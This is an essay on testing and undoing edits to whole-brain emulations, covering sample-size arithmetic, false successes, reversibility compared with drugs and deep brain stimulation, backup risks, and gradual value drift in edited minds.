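A test has to be reliable, meaning it gives consistent results, and valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to. Linssen and Koene describe one way to check reliability, which is to split a test into halves and compare the scores. Validity is a particular problem when an editor selects emulations by their scores. Twenty generations of breeding from the best N-back performers might produce an emulation that is excellent at N-back but no better at following a complicated conversation. The editor can guard against this by reserving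 some tests that are never used for selection.

A copy could also do well on all these tests while being miserable, so the editor would need questionnaires about mood, psychiatric interviews, and records of how the copy sleeps, eats and gets on with other people. Shulman also suggests staged situations, though he meant them for screening emulations for loyalty. An editor might leave each copy in charge of a colleague's money, or have a friend insult it. Such a scene works only once with a living person, but an editor with a saved state can stage it for a hundred test copies and a hundred control copies, each meeting it for the first time. If twenty of the test copies kept the money and only two of the controls did, the edit would have changed something that memory tests don't measure.

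Finally, the editor can examine the copy's neural activity directly. Linssen and Koene suggest measuring how often neurons fire, how much the intervals between impulses vary, how closely groups of neurons fire together, and how the whole network responds to a stimulus. The editor might then notice unusual synchrony before the copy had a seizure. But they point out that nobody can yet interpret such activity in general. An editor could see that a region had become more active and still not know whether the copy had become less kind.

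More tests also mean more false alarms. If the editor checks each edit for harm on 40 measures, and each measure has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless edit will set off two alarms on average. If the measures are independent, an editor who discarded every edit that raised an alarm would throw away about 87 per cent of the harmless ones. It would be better to repeat the measures that raised an alarm on fresh copies, and to discard the edit if the alarm came back.

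### Why copies make experiments smaller

Karnofsky uses meditation to show why experiments on people are difficult. People who meditate differ in many ways from people who don't, so a simple comparison is misleading. Randomly assigning people to meditate or not solves this problem, but only if there are enough of them for their differences to average out. Copies made from one saved state have no such differences at the start.

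The saving is easy to calculate. Take a test scaled like an IQ test, on which people's scores have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 15 points. An edit adds 3 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose that lasting differences between people account for 90 per cent of the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and that luck and passing moods account for the rest. The number needed in each group is

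n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² v / d²

where d is the size of the effect in standard deviations and v is the share of the variance that remains within a group. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false positive at 5 per cent, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With ordinary people v is 1, and each group needs about 390. With copies v is 0.1, and 39 pairs of test and control copies are enough.

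Living volunteers can get some of this advantage by acting as their own controls. In a crossover trial, each takes a drug for one month and a placebo for another. If the drug works equally well for everyone, about 39 volunteers would be enough here too. But by the second month they have already practiced the test, and the design doesn't work for anything irreversible, such as surgery. With copies, the edited copy and its control both take the test for the first time, and the edit doesn't have to wear off.

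Giving a test copy and a control copy identical surroundings and random noise would remove the remaining 10 per cent of the variance, but only briefly. The edit makes a few neurons fire differently, the brain amplifies the difference, and soon the two copies are having different conversations and chance affects each one separately.

Screening many edits at once further reduces the number of copies needed, because all the test copies can share one group of controls. Suppose the editor wants to screen 1,000 edits for 3-point gains, looks only for improvements, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of passing a useless edit. With separate controls, each edit needs about 31 pairs, or 62,000 copies in total. With a shared group of 1,000 controls, each edit needs only 16 test copies, and the total falls to 17,000. That is well within the thousands or millions of copies that Shulman and Sotala imagine,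 although running them would still take time and computing power.

### A thousand copies of one person

Because all these copies are of one person, testing an edit on them can show very precisely how it affects her, but very little about how it would affect anyone else.

Suppose the true effect of an edit varies from person to person with a standard deviation of t, and scores vary among copies of the same person with a standard deviation of w. If k people each supply m pairs of copies, the variance of the estimated average effect is

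t²/k + 2w²/(km)

Adding copies shrinks only the second term. On the IQ-like scale, w is about 4.7 points. If t is 6 points, testing a thousand pairs from one person leaves an uncertainty of about 6 points in the average effect on people in general. Using a fifth as many copies, with ten pairs from each of 20 people, reduces it to 1.4 points. With the same t, an edit that raised scores by 3 points on average would still lower them for about three people in ten.

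Karnofsky suggests that even if only a few digital people experimented on copies of themselves, many others could learn from the results. This would be true of edits that affect most people in the same way. Shulman expects some successful changes to depend on peculiarities of the person tested and others to work for unrelated emulations. He thinks the more the changes depend on such peculiarities, the greater the advantage for a large group of copies of one person, since each copy could use what the others learned.

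An emulation that only wants to improve itself is right to test an edit on copies of itself alone, but it needs to start them from more than one saved state. If it started a thousand copies from the same calm morning, it would learn little about how the edited mind would cope with grief or a week of poor sleep.

### False successes

When most edits are useless, many of those that pass a test will have passed by luck. Suppose an editor screens 1,000 edits, of which 10 help and the rest do nothing. The test has an 80 per cent chance of passing a helpful edit and a 5 per cent chance of passing a useless one.

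| | Edits that help | Useless edits | Share of survivors that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| After one test | 8 | about 50 | 14% |
| After two independent tests | about 6 | 2 or 3 | 72% |
| After three | about 5 | probably none | 98% |

An editor who adopted everything that passed the first test would be wrong six times out of seven. The second test removes most of the false successes but also loses one or two good edits. Since only about 58 edits are left by then, the editor could test each one on more copies. Using two and a half times as many would raise the second test's power to 99 per cent and keep nearly all of the eight good edits.

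The figures hold only if the useless edits are neutral and the second test is independent of the first. If most of the useless edits do harm, fewer will pass by luck. Using fresh copies is not enough to make the tests independent. An edit that scores well only because it suits one kind of question will score well on that kind again, so the second test should use different questions.

The edit with the highest score may still be useless. The best of 1,000 useless edits will look about 3.2 standard errors better than no change. A standard error is the typical amount by which chance shifts an average. With 16 test copies for each edit, 3.2 standard errors is nearly 4 points on the IQ-like scale, more than the 3 points a working edit really adds.

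Breeding schemes are especially vulnerable to this because each generation starts from the last one's winners. Suppose an editor makes 1,000 test copies, each with a different random edit. The edits lower the score by 3 points on average, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points. If every copy takes the test once, the winner will score about 14 points above the unedited average, almost entirely by luck. On average, such a winner would really be about half a point worse than the original, so an editor who bred from it would be making the emulation worse while appearing to make great progress.

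If each variant were tested on sixteen copies instead of one, luck would largely average out, and the winning variant would actually be about two and a half points better than the original, even though the typical edit did harm. Mennen's proposal could therefore work as a search method if some variants are truly better and each gets enough copies. The brief descriptions of breeding from the best performers don't mention this repetition, which multiplies the number of copies by 16.

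### Ruling out harm

Even if no test copy is harmed, it takes many copies to show that an edit's risk is low. If each copy has a probability p of coming to harm, the probability that none of n copies is harmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives a value for p of about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 3,000 test copies show no harm, the editor can be 95 per cent confident that the risk is below about 0.1 per cent. Lowering that limit to one in a million would take about three million copies, all unharmed.

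An emulation that adopted 50 edits, each with a risk of harm at the 0.1 per cent limit, would have nearly a 5 per cent chance of being harmed by at least one.

The rule covers only harms that appear before the test ends, and only minds like the one tested. Suppose an edit harms the one person in 50 whose brain has a certain feature. Copies of a single volunteer either all have that feature or all lack it, so there is a 98 per cent chance that a test on 3,000 copies would show no harm. The same test on 3,000 different people would harm about 60 of them.

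The calculation is also too simple for harms that can occur without the edit. If 1 per cent of control copies become depressed during the test, a few cases among the edited copies would not show that the edit caused depression. The editor would need about 2,300 edited copies and 2,300 controls to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that an edit had doubled the rate to 2 per cent. An experiment with 39 pairs would be nearly worthless as a safety test for common problems like low mood, which seem the most likely harms from a drug-like edit.

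### When the emulation itself is wrong

Every copy inherits the mistakes in the original emulation. If the scan missed some synapses, all the copies lack them, so running more copies won't average the mistake away. Comparing edited copies with unedited controls cancels out mistakes that affect both equally, but not mistakes that the edit makes worse.

Linssen and Koene describe an error that could behave this way. A computer simulates a brain in short time steps. If the steps are too long, neurons fire together when they shouldn't, and this false synchrony fades as the steps get shorter. Suppose the steps are just short enough for the unedited brain, and an edit makes some neurons fire faster. The test copies might then show synchrony that the controls don't, and the editor would blame the edit for a fault in the arithmetic. False synchrony might just as easily raise a score, and then the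 editor would adopt an edit that stopped working on a better computer.

The remedy is to run both kinds of copy again with jumps half as long. If the difference between them stays the same, the length of the jumps probably didn't cause it. Linssen and Koene recommend similar comparisons, between versions of a model with different settings, to check the simulation itself. Each halving roughly doubles the computing, so an editor would probably save this check for edits that had already passed tests that need less computing.

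Rounding can also change the edit. Linssen and Koene note that some models store numbers with only eight bits, which allow 256 levels. If an editor tries to strengthen every synapse by 3 per cent and the computer rounds to the nearest level, a synapse at level 200 moves to 206, but synapses at level 16 or below do not change. The edit therefore strengthens only the stronger synapses, which may have different effects from strengthening all of them.

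The hardest modelling mistake to catch is one that the edit repairs. Suppose the modellers had set dopamine breakdown in the prefrontal cortex too high, so that the emulation had a worse working memory than the person it came from. Slowing the breakdown would then raise its score every time the test was repeated, however many copies were used. The gain would be real, but it would only restore the working memory the person had, and other emulations could not use it to decide whether to make the same edit.

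To find this out, the editor needs the person's own scores from before the scan. Linssen and Koene advise giving an emulation its first tests straight after uploading, because such a drastic change of circumstances could itself alter personality, desires and goals. They consider even comprehensive tests necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity, so a flaw of this kind could go undetected for years. If the operator eventually corrected the dopamine setting in a new version of the model, the old edit would push dopamine above the person's natural level, and the emulation would have to retest the edit.

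## Safety compared with surgery and drugs on a living brain

Some harmful edits will pass every test, so an emulation's safety also depends on what it can undo. Doctors call some treatments of living brains reversible, but the word has three meanings, and a treatment can be reversible in one sense but not the others.

### What "reversible" can mean

A treatment is stoppable if someone can end it at will. It fades if its effects die away once it ends. It is restorable if someone can put the brain back into exactly the state it was in before.

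A treatment is stoppable if the patient or doctor can choose when it ends. Its effects fade if, after it ends, the brain approaches the state it would by then have been in without treatment, until the gap is no larger than the brain's ordinary variation. It is restorable if someone can set the brain back to its state at the start of treatment.

If a woman takes a drug from January to June and its effects then fade, by August she will be roughly the person she would have been without it, and she will remember the spring. Restoring her from a copy saved in January would instead return her to how she was then, with no memory of the spring.

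Most drugs are stoppable, and their effects fade as the body gets rid of them, though what a patient learned or decided while taking them stays with her. Removing brain tissue is irreversible in all three senses. *Unilateral Microelectrode Recording–Guided Pallidotomy in Advanced Parkinson's Disease* describes an operation in which surgeons destroy a small part of a movement-control area deep in the brain. Because they could not undo the damage, the surgeons checked speech, sensation, vision and short-term memory while they operated. None of their patients had a haemorrhage or an infection, and the operation leaves no device behind to break. An irreversible procedure can therefore be fairly safe in other ways.

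Deep brain stimulation is partly reversible. A surgeon inserts a thin electrode into the brain and connects it to a pulse generator under the skin. A doctor can later turn the current down or off, and most of its effects then fade, but this doesn't repair tissue the electrode damaged on its way in.

A new epilepsy treatment combines surgery with a drug. elDiarioAR's *Inyectar un virus en el cerebro para frenar las crisis epilépticas* describes how surgeons in Beijing injected three men with a harmless virus carrying a gene that makes neurons sensitive to clozapine, an antipsychotic. The men then took very low doses of clozapine. About two months later, two of them had gone from 4.5 seizures a month to 0.5, and the third from four to none. One man unexpectedly stopped taking the drug, had two seizures, and had no more after he resumed. The drug's effect therefore seems to fade when a patient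 stops taking it, but the added gene presumably stays in his neurons. The trial had no control group, and Business Today's *Epilepsy breakthrough* notes that the treatment's long-term safety is unknown.

A saved state lets the operator stop the edited run and start again from x(0), which has no trace of the edit, but it does not make the edit's effects fade. Restarting restores the mind as it was at the save, not y(t). The closest match to y(t) is an unedited control copy that has kept running in the meantime, but it will remember its own months rather than the edited copy's.

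### Electrodes in living brains

Deep brain stimulation is a useful comparison because doctors have recorded its complications in tens of thousands of patients. Rasiah, Maheshwary and colleagues, in *Complications of Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson Disease*, pooled 262 studies covering 21,261 people. According to a table in the review *Deep Brain Stimulation*, they found that 4.2 per cent of patients had an infection, 3.3 per cent had a misplaced electrode, and 2.4 per cent had bleeding in the brain.

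Other estimates of bleeding range from under 1 per cent to 5 per cent, partly because many bleeds cause no symptoms and researchers find them only if they look. *Cerebral Intraparenchymal Hemorrhage due to Implantation of Electrodes for Deep Brain Stimulation* puts the overall rate at 2 to 5 per cent of patients, with upper estimates of 2.1 per cent for bleeding with symptoms, 1.7 per cent for permanent damage and 0.2 per cent for death. A young and healthy person might do better, since most of these patients have Parkinson's disease and older people bleed more often, but the evidence for this is weak. *Complications and Ethical Challenges in Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders* reports bleeding in 2.2 to 2.6 per cent of patients treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder, even though psychiatric patients are typically younger than Parkinson's patients.

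The measured infection rate for implanted stimulators depends partly on how long patients are followed. *Neurostimulation device infection control in China and the United States* cites a pooled rate of 5 per cent from 66 studies, with a quarter of infections appearing more than 90 days after surgery. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Movement Disorders in Spain* found infections in only 1.58 per cent of 4,883 hospital admissions for implantation. A record of one hospital stay would miss most infections that started after the patient went home, though Spanish surgeons may also have been unusually careful. Surgeons usually have to remove an infected implant, according to *The comparison of DBS and RNS for adult drug-resistant epilepsy*.

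In a living brain, gathering better information about where to intervene can cause further injury. To find the right spot, surgeons may first lower fine electrodes that pick up the firing of nearby neurons. Rasiah's team found that the risk of bleeding rose when surgeons made more than one such pass. An editor, by contrast, can read any variable in an emulation without disturbing it.

The effects on mood are harder to establish. *Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* (Lellis, Herbas and da Silva, 2024) reviewed 11 studies of electrodes in a common target for Parkinson's disease. Depression was the most frequent psychiatric problem, and two studies reported mania. In another study, seven of 22 patients developed psychosis, delirium or similar problems soon after surgery. *Predictors of deep brain stimulation response in patients with obsessive compulsive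 disorder* reports that the most common side effect of stimulation in these patients was a short period of hypomania, a milder form of mania. Six of the studies it covers also reported suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or deaths by suicide. These patients were severely ill before the operation, and in most cases nobody could tell whether the treatment had contributed.

Studies of personality have produced conflicting results. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation*, 49 people with Parkinson's disease named the characteristics they most feared losing. They and their care partners rated those characteristics over time, and the ratings went up after the operation. In *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*, 17 patients looked back on their treatment; 12 thought they had become less extraverted and 11 thought they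 had become more neurotic. Of their 17 close relatives, 14 also reported that the patients had become more neurotic.

I would put more weight on ratings made over time than on memories of what someone was like four years earlier, the typical gap for those 17 patients. Eleven of the 17 reported becoming less conscientious, but the electrode may not be the cause, because ten of 15 patients who received a drug through a pump and had no electrode reported the same change. All of them had Parkinson's disease, which can change personality by itself. *Caregivers' burden and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson disease* summarises interviews in which some patients and caregivers felt that stimulation had brought back the person who existed before the illness.

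Nobody can check what any of these patients would have been like without treatment. An emulation of the same patient could be run with and without simulated stimulation, and comparing the runs would separate the effects of the treatment from those of the disease, provided the model reproduced the disease correctly.

### Edits, drugs and surgery side by side

The table compares an edit to an emulation that can make copies with the main ways of changing a living brain.

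| | Edit | Drug | Deep brain stimulation | Removal of tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage on the way in | none from the edit, but scanning may destroy the original brain | side effects elsewhere in the body | bleeding, infection, misplaced electrode | lost tissue, and the risks of surgery |
| Precision | any variable the model stores | wherever the drug's target occurs | tissue around the electrode | a region the surgeon can reach |
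| Observing the effect | every stored variable, though many are hard to interpret | behaviour, scans, blood tests | symptoms, and activity near the electrode | symptoms and scans |
| Number of trials | thousands at once | several, one after another | one implant, many settings | one, occasionally a second |
| Controls | unedited copies | a placebo, in the same person or in others | the same person with the current off | other patients |
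| Reversibility | stoppable and restorable; effects vanish on restoring | usually stoppable and fading | current is stoppable and mostly fades; injury may not | none |
| Who bears a failure | test copies, then the emulation that adopts the edit | trial volunteers, then patients | the patient | the patient |

The edit has the best entry in nearly every row of the table, but surgery sets too low a standard for safety. People accept the risks of a brain electrode because they are seriously ill and hope for a large benefit. A healthy person who wanted a better memory would choose between taking a drug and doing nothing, so the edit should be compared with those.

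A drug is safer than an ordinary edit in one respect, because it wears off unless the patient takes more, while the edit stays in place until somebody removes it. A patient who feels uneasy and stops taking the drug, or who forgets a dose, drifts back towards normal without having to work out what went wrong. An editor could make edits expire too, say after a subjective month, unless an unedited copy of the emulation agrees to renew them. Expiry would remove the edit but not whatever the brain had learned under its influence.

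### Virtual patients

Epilepsy researchers already try out operations on computer models of individual patients' brains, which is the closest existing practice to testing a change on a copy of an emulation.

Drugs fail to control seizures in about 30 per cent of people with epilepsy. For many of them, the best hope is surgery to remove the epileptogenic zone, the tissue that must be removed for the seizures to stop. *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives long-term success rates of 60 to 80 per cent when the zone is in the temporal lobe and 40 to 60 per cent when it is elsewhere. No test measures the zone directly. Doctors infer it from scans, symptoms and, often, seizures recorded by electrodes temporarily placed inside the brain.

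A group at Aix-Marseille University developed the Virtual Epileptic Patient to help with this. *Emerging personalized virtual brain models* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. Software divides an MRI scan of the patient's brain into regions, and a second kind of scan shows how strongly the regions connect. A small set of equations, called the Epileptor, simulates each region and can switch between normal activity and a seizure. A computer adjusts the regions' settings, such as how excitable each one is, until the model's seizures resemble those recorded from the patient. The most excitable regions are the likely source. Researchers can also remove a region from the model and check whether the seizures still occur.

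Fitting the model takes thousands of simulations. Viktor Jirsa, whose team developed the technology, has said that 20 minutes of brain-scan recordings could take more than two days of computing, according to *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026).

The method has done reasonably well on past cases. The French team tried it on 53 patients, and about 60 per cent of the regions it picked out matched the doctors' conclusions. Twenty-five of the patients had surgery. Among those whose seizures stopped, an average of 2.8 per cent of the regions the model had picked out lay outside the tissue that surgeons removed, compared with 40.7 per cent among those whose seizures did not stop.

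This fits the idea that the unsuccessful operations left part of the zone behind. But the same pattern would appear if larger operations worked better, because a larger operation removes more of whatever the model picks out. Small studies in this field have also given misleading results before. Zhao and colleagues describe early work in which surgeons had removed highly connected "hubs" in nine of the 14 patients who became seizure-free and in none of the eight who did not. In a later study of 94 patients, measures of this kind did not predict the outcome well.

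A randomised trial called EPINOV should give a better answer. Institut de Neurosciences des Systèmes' *Closing Ceremony of RHU-EPINOV project* (2023) reports that 12 French centres had enrolled 356 patients and the team had produced 166 virtual-brain reports. Surgeons see the model's results for one group and plan as usual for the other, and the investigators compare how often patients in each group have seizures. Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry, *Improving Epilepsy Surgery Management and Prognosis Using Virtual Epileptic Patient Software*, lists the trial as open label, meaning that doctors and patients know who is in which group, so their expectations could affect the results.

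Zhao and colleagues still had no outcome to report in September 2026. EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial*, an account of a December 2025 meeting, reports that the evaluation phase should end by late 2026, with analysis to follow. At that meeting the team presented a patient whose seizures could have been stopped by a smaller operation, according to the model. The case is encouraging, but the prediction can't be tested on this patient, who has already had the larger operation.

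These models are very far from emulations. *Virtual brain twins for stimulation in epilepsy* (Wang, Dollomaja and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed version, which covers the cortex with 20,284 points, each standing for about ten square millimetres. Its equations model how a seizure starts, spreads and stops, but do not represent individual neurons or synapses. By Sandberg and Bostrom's definitions, it simulates some of the brain's electrical output but does not emulate the brain. It has no memories to test, so surgeons cannot use it to predict whether an operation will damage a patient's memory. *Emerging technologies and strategies in epilepsy surgery* (2026) still describes such effects as challenging to predict.

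Test results also carry over much more directly for an emulation, because the test copy and the mind that adopts the edit are the same kind of thing. After a virtual operation succeeds, a surgeon still has to cut a living brain, and any error in the model can harm the patient. *Literature-Guided Minimax Optimization of Virtual Epilepsy Neurostimulation* (2026), which uses such models to search for good stimulation settings, warns that "the virtual patient is not a real patient".

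Virtual patients do have one advantage over emulations, which is that experiments on them are easier to justify ethically. EBRAINS quotes Lia Domide, who works on the technology, as saying that people now see a digital twin as "an ethical 'guinea pig'". That description seems reasonable for a model made of a few thousand equations about seizures, but a copy detailed enough to reveal a change of personality might itself be someone whom a failed test could harm.

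### What restoring a backup undoes

Restoring a state saved before a bad edit removes the edit, but also everything the emulation has learned since the save. If a fault takes three subjective years to appear, undoing the edit means losing three years of friendships, skills and work. Saving more often doesn't help, because every state saved after the edit contains the edit.

How bad it is to restore an emulation from a backup depends partly on one's view of personal survival. Shulman notes that on views that emphasise psychological similarity, replacing an emulation with a copy from the previous night might be no worse than waking after a wild party with no memory of it. That comparison is fairly persuasive for one night but much less so for three years, during which the emulation may have married or written a book. Restoring a backup therefore becomes less attractive the longer a fault takes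 to find.

The emulation could keep its memories by reversing only the edit, for instance by returning dopamine breakdown to its old rate. But its synapses would have spent three years adapting to the extra dopamine, so the resulting brain would match neither the old one nor the edited one. An editor should test that change on copies too. Alternatively, the edited emulation could write its restored self a long letter with facts and warnings, but the restored self would have to relearn the piano.

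Restoring an emulation also does not undo its effects on the world. Suppose an edit makes an emulation reckless, and over a month it spends its savings, insults its sister and sends a colleague's secrets to a newspaper. The restored version will remember none of this, but the money will be gone and its sister will still be angry. Any copies the reckless version made of itself will also keep running unless someone stops them.

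Before any of this matters, somebody has to notice the fault, be free to restore the emulation, and have an intact saved state to use. Let h be the chance that an adopted edit is harmful, and let d, f and s be the chances that each of those conditions holds, given that the earlier ones do. The chance of lasting harm is then

h(1 − dfs)

The values in this example are invented but plausible. If 5 per cent of adopted edits are harmful, people notice 80 per cent of the harms, they are free to act in 90 per cent of those cases, and the saved state works 99 per cent of the time, each edit has a 1.4 per cent chance of causing lasting harm. That is close to the upper estimate for permanent damage from a bleed after electrode surgery. A perfect storage system would hardly change the chance of lasting harm, but noticing 95 per cent of the harms would cut it to about 0.8 per cent.

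An edited emulation might not be restored to its earlier state. It might refuse, an employer that owns the computer might prefer the edited worker because it produces more, or the emulation might be unable to afford the change. Shulman expects that in an unregulated market, copying would drive wages down until emulations earned just enough to pay for their own hardware. If an edit raised output by 10 per cent and all competitors had adopted it, an emulation that went back to its old state might no longer earn enough to pay for its computer.

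### The scan, and the risks of being software

The comparison so far assumes the person is already an emulation. A living person who wants to modify herself more safely would first have to become one. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan requires technicians to cut up the brain, so the original does not survive.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person survives being scanned and emulated. Shulman cites a survey about a case in which a machine destroys someone's body and a functionally identical copy appears elsewhere. More than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. If scanning kills the person, no later gain in the safety of self-modification can make up for that from her point of view. Someone who is already dying, or who has arranged for a scan after death, has much less to lose. The safety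 argument is therefore strong only for existing emulations, and gives a healthy person little reason to be scanned.

An emulation also faces dangers that a living brain does not. Shulman thinks the incentive to pirate emulations would be unprecedented, because their labour would make up a far larger share of business costs than any program does today. A thief with a saved state could edit it, test it and put it to work, and the victim's backups would not help the stolen copy. Privacy is already a concern with far cruder models. *Cohort-amortized personalization* (2026) deals with the trade-off between the usefulness of virtual brain twins and the privacy of patients' data.

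Extra backups protect against loss but make theft more likely. Suppose that each stored copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of being destroyed and a 1 per cent chance of being stolen, and that these events are independent. With three copies, the chance of losing all of them in a year falls to one in a million, while the chance that a thief gets at least one rises to nearly 3 per cent. Encryption would reduce the risk from theft, but someone would have to keep the key safe, and losing it would make the backups useless.

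Tampering could be worse than theft, because the emulation might never learn of it. An intruder could alter a saved state and wait for its owner to restore it. Operators could guard against this by storing a digital fingerprint of each state somewhere else. A fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole file, and recalculating it would almost certainly give a different number if anyone had altered the file.

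Ordinary faults are more likely than either. A review of 240 studies, which *Deep Brain Stimulation* also tabulates, found faulty pulse generators in 3.25 per cent of patients with brain implants and broken electrode leads in 2.56 per cent. Those patients' brains still work without the device, but an emulation cannot run without its computer. A crash would do little harm if the emulation had been saved recently, but a faster emulation has to be saved more often. At a speed-up of 1,000, a backup made every calendar day can be 2.7 subjective years out of date. To lose at most one subjective day, the operator would have to save the emulation every 86 seconds. If a full copy takes nearly three hours, saving that often would require storage more than 100 times faster, or a way to save only what had changed.

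### Safer edits, and more of them

If each edit is easy to make and undo, people will probably make more edits and try bolder ones, so the total risk could rise even if each edit is safer.

Suppose testing and backups reduce the chance of lasting harm to 0.1 per cent per edit, one-seventeenth of the upper estimate of 1.7 per cent for permanent damage from an electrode. An emulation that adopts one such edit a week would match the surgical patient's total risk in about four months. If easy recovery leads it to make larger changes, with a risk of 0.3 per cent each, it would pass the surgical figure after six. These totals assume that the risk per edit doesn't grow as edits accumulate, and Yudkowsky gave reasons to think it would.

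A higher total risk could still be worth taking for an emulation, since it may get 100 improvements while the surgical patient gets one treatment. But Shulman points out that competition could force nearly everyone to adopt changes that raise productivity, even if they also raise the risk of insanity or altered values.

An emulation that does have a choice could set a limit on its total risk and divide it among the edits it expects to make. To keep the total for 100 edits to about 1 per cent, it would have to limit the risk of each to 0.01 per cent. By the rule of three, it would need to test an edit on about 30,000 copies, with none harmed, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the edit meets that standard. Testing all 100 edits would take three million copies.

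## Harms that a test would miss

An emulation can undo a bad edit only if somebody notices the harm. In 2009 Yudkowsky warned that some faults might escape notice. One kind is latent harm, such as a form of madness that might develop during the test but show only after it ends. Another is value drift, a gradual change in what a mind cares about that its earlier self would not have endorsed. If each edit slightly altered an emulation's emotional balance, its goals might shift too slowly for it to notice. An edit can also damage the ability to judge edits, so that even an obvious harm may look like an improvement.

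### Damage that takes time to appear

Some faults build up. Suppose an edit to the learning rule makes a group of synapses strengthen by an extra 0.01 per cent each subjective day. After a month they would be 0.3 per cent too strong, which hardly anyone would detect, but after ten years the excess would be 44 per cent.

Other faults appear only when something triggers them. Yudkowsky points out that lack of sleep, drugs and brain tumours can all bring on psychosis. An edit might reduce the amount of lost sleep needed to cause it, and a test in which every copy slept well would miss this.

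Edits can also clash. An emulation that has adopted 100 edits has 4,950 pairs of edits that could clash. If one pair in 10,000 clashes seriously, the chance of at least one serious clash is 39 per cent. Testing each new edit on copies that already carry the earlier ones would expose clashes that appear immediately, but not those that take years to appear.

The longer a test lasts, the more slow faults it catches. Suppose, for illustration, that half of them appear within five subjective years, half of the remainder within the next five, and so on. A test lasting T subjective years would then catch a proportion 1 − 2^(−T/5) of them, which is 13 per cent for one year, 75 per cent for ten and 94 per cent for twenty. Nobody knows how quickly such faults would actually appear after edits to a brain, and the rate probably varies a great deal between kinds of edit.

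Testing a single edit by running 39 pairs of copies for ten subjective years takes 780 subjective years of computing. The wait is under four days if the copies run at 1,000 times natural speed, but it is ten years at natural speed, and competition would give editors a strong reason to stop early.

Even a small risk per edit becomes serious when an emulation adopts many. If each adopted edit has a probability p of causing serious harm that nobody detected, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such harm after n edits is

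1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each edit has a 1 per cent chance of causing a harm that the test misses, the chance of at least one such harm passes one half at the 69th edit and reaches 63 per cent after 100. Yudkowsky expected the brain to tolerate each further change less well than the last. If the risk per edit starts at 1 per cent and is multiplied by 1.02 with each edit, the chance of harm after 100 edits is about 96 per cent. Adding more test copies would not help much, because the rule of three limits only the risk of harms that appear before the test ends.

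An editor could keep some test copies running after the emulation has adopted the edit. If the copies run ten times as fast as the emulation, a fault that takes six years to develop will appear in them when the emulation has had the edit for about seven months. The emulation would then lose about seven months instead of six years by going back to its saved state. But once the emulation adopts another edit, its brain no longer matches those of the copies, so it needs a new set for every edit, and somebody has to pay to run them all.

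### Values that move a little at a time

Suppose each edit shifts how much an emulation cares about its friends by 0.05 standard deviations of the spread among ordinary people. If 100 shifts all go in the same direction, they add up to 5 standard deviations, and only about one person in 3.5 million is that far from the average in that direction. If the directions are random, the shifts mostly cancel. The typical total is then 0.05 × √100, or 0.5 standard deviations, which is enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 69th.

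Random drift is therefore much less worrying, but not harmless. If 40 independent values each drift by 0.5, the emulation is about a third as far from its original as two strangers typically are from each other, even though no single value has changed much.

Drift in one direction is likely because editors choose edits for a purpose. If they choose the ones that raise output, and an emulation that cares slightly less about its friends has more hours for work, then edits that weaken friendship will pass more often than edits that strengthen it, even if nobody intends this.

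An editor who compared each version only with the one before it would probably miss a gradual trend. The 39 pairs of copies that could detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would have only an 11 per cent chance of detecting a shift of 0.05. Detecting that shift would take about 630 pairs, even on the optimistic assumption that tests can measure kindness or loyalty as reliably as ability. After ten such shifts, though, the emulation would differ from its original by half a standard deviation, which about seven pairs would be enough to show. The editor needs the comparison with the original to detect accumulated drift, and the one with the predecessor to help find the edit responsible.

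The saved original has not aged, however. An emulation that has lived for ten years since the save would have changed somewhat even without edits. To isolate the effect of the edits, the editor also has to compare the edited emulation with an unedited copy that has lived for the same ten years.

Even an emulation that can see the drift may not want to stop it. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay about commitment, describes a case in which someone offers Gandhi a million dollars for each pill he takes, and each pill makes him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He decides that he can safely take five and give the money to charity. After those five he is slightly less of a pacifist, and he is again comfortable with becoming 5 per cent worse, so he takes five more. If he keeps reasoning this way, he ends up a murderer, which the original Gandhi would have refused to become for any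 sum.

The essay's remedy is to set a limit beforehand and attach a penalty to breaking it. Gandhi could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth pill. An emulation could do better by giving an unedited copy sole power to permit edits. Any limit will be somewhat arbitrary and will sometimes block a change that the original would have welcomed after more thought.

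### When the edit changes the judge

An unedited copy has to hold the permission, because the edit itself may make the edited mind approve of its new state. The clearest case is wireheading, which Sotala describes as a mind changing itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it is not. In his example, an upload has made itself believe that its dead friends are alive, and it sees nothing to repair.

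Other people could discover that delusion fairly easily, because they can check whether the friends are dead. It would be harder to catch an edit that made an emulation more satisfied with its own work, or less interested in criticism. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described a mild version of this after taking an antidepressant, which greatly improved their energy and mood but also made them inclined to pointless arguments. They doubted that they would have noticed the stubbornness if they had been less introspective. This is only one anecdote, but if the drug had also dulled their introspection, they would have reported only the better mood.

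An edited mind's approval may be only weak evidence that the edit was good. Suppose that an edit is equally likely to be good or bad, and that the emulation approves of 95 per cent of good edits and 90 per cent of bad ones, because a bad edit affects its judgement. Its approval then raises the chance that the edit was good from 50 per cent to just over 51. If unedited judges approve of 80 per cent of good edits and 20 per cent of bad ones, their approval raises the chance to 80 per cent. In this example, the edited mind's disapproval is stronger evidence than its approval, since it raises the chance that the edit was bad from 50 per cent to 67.

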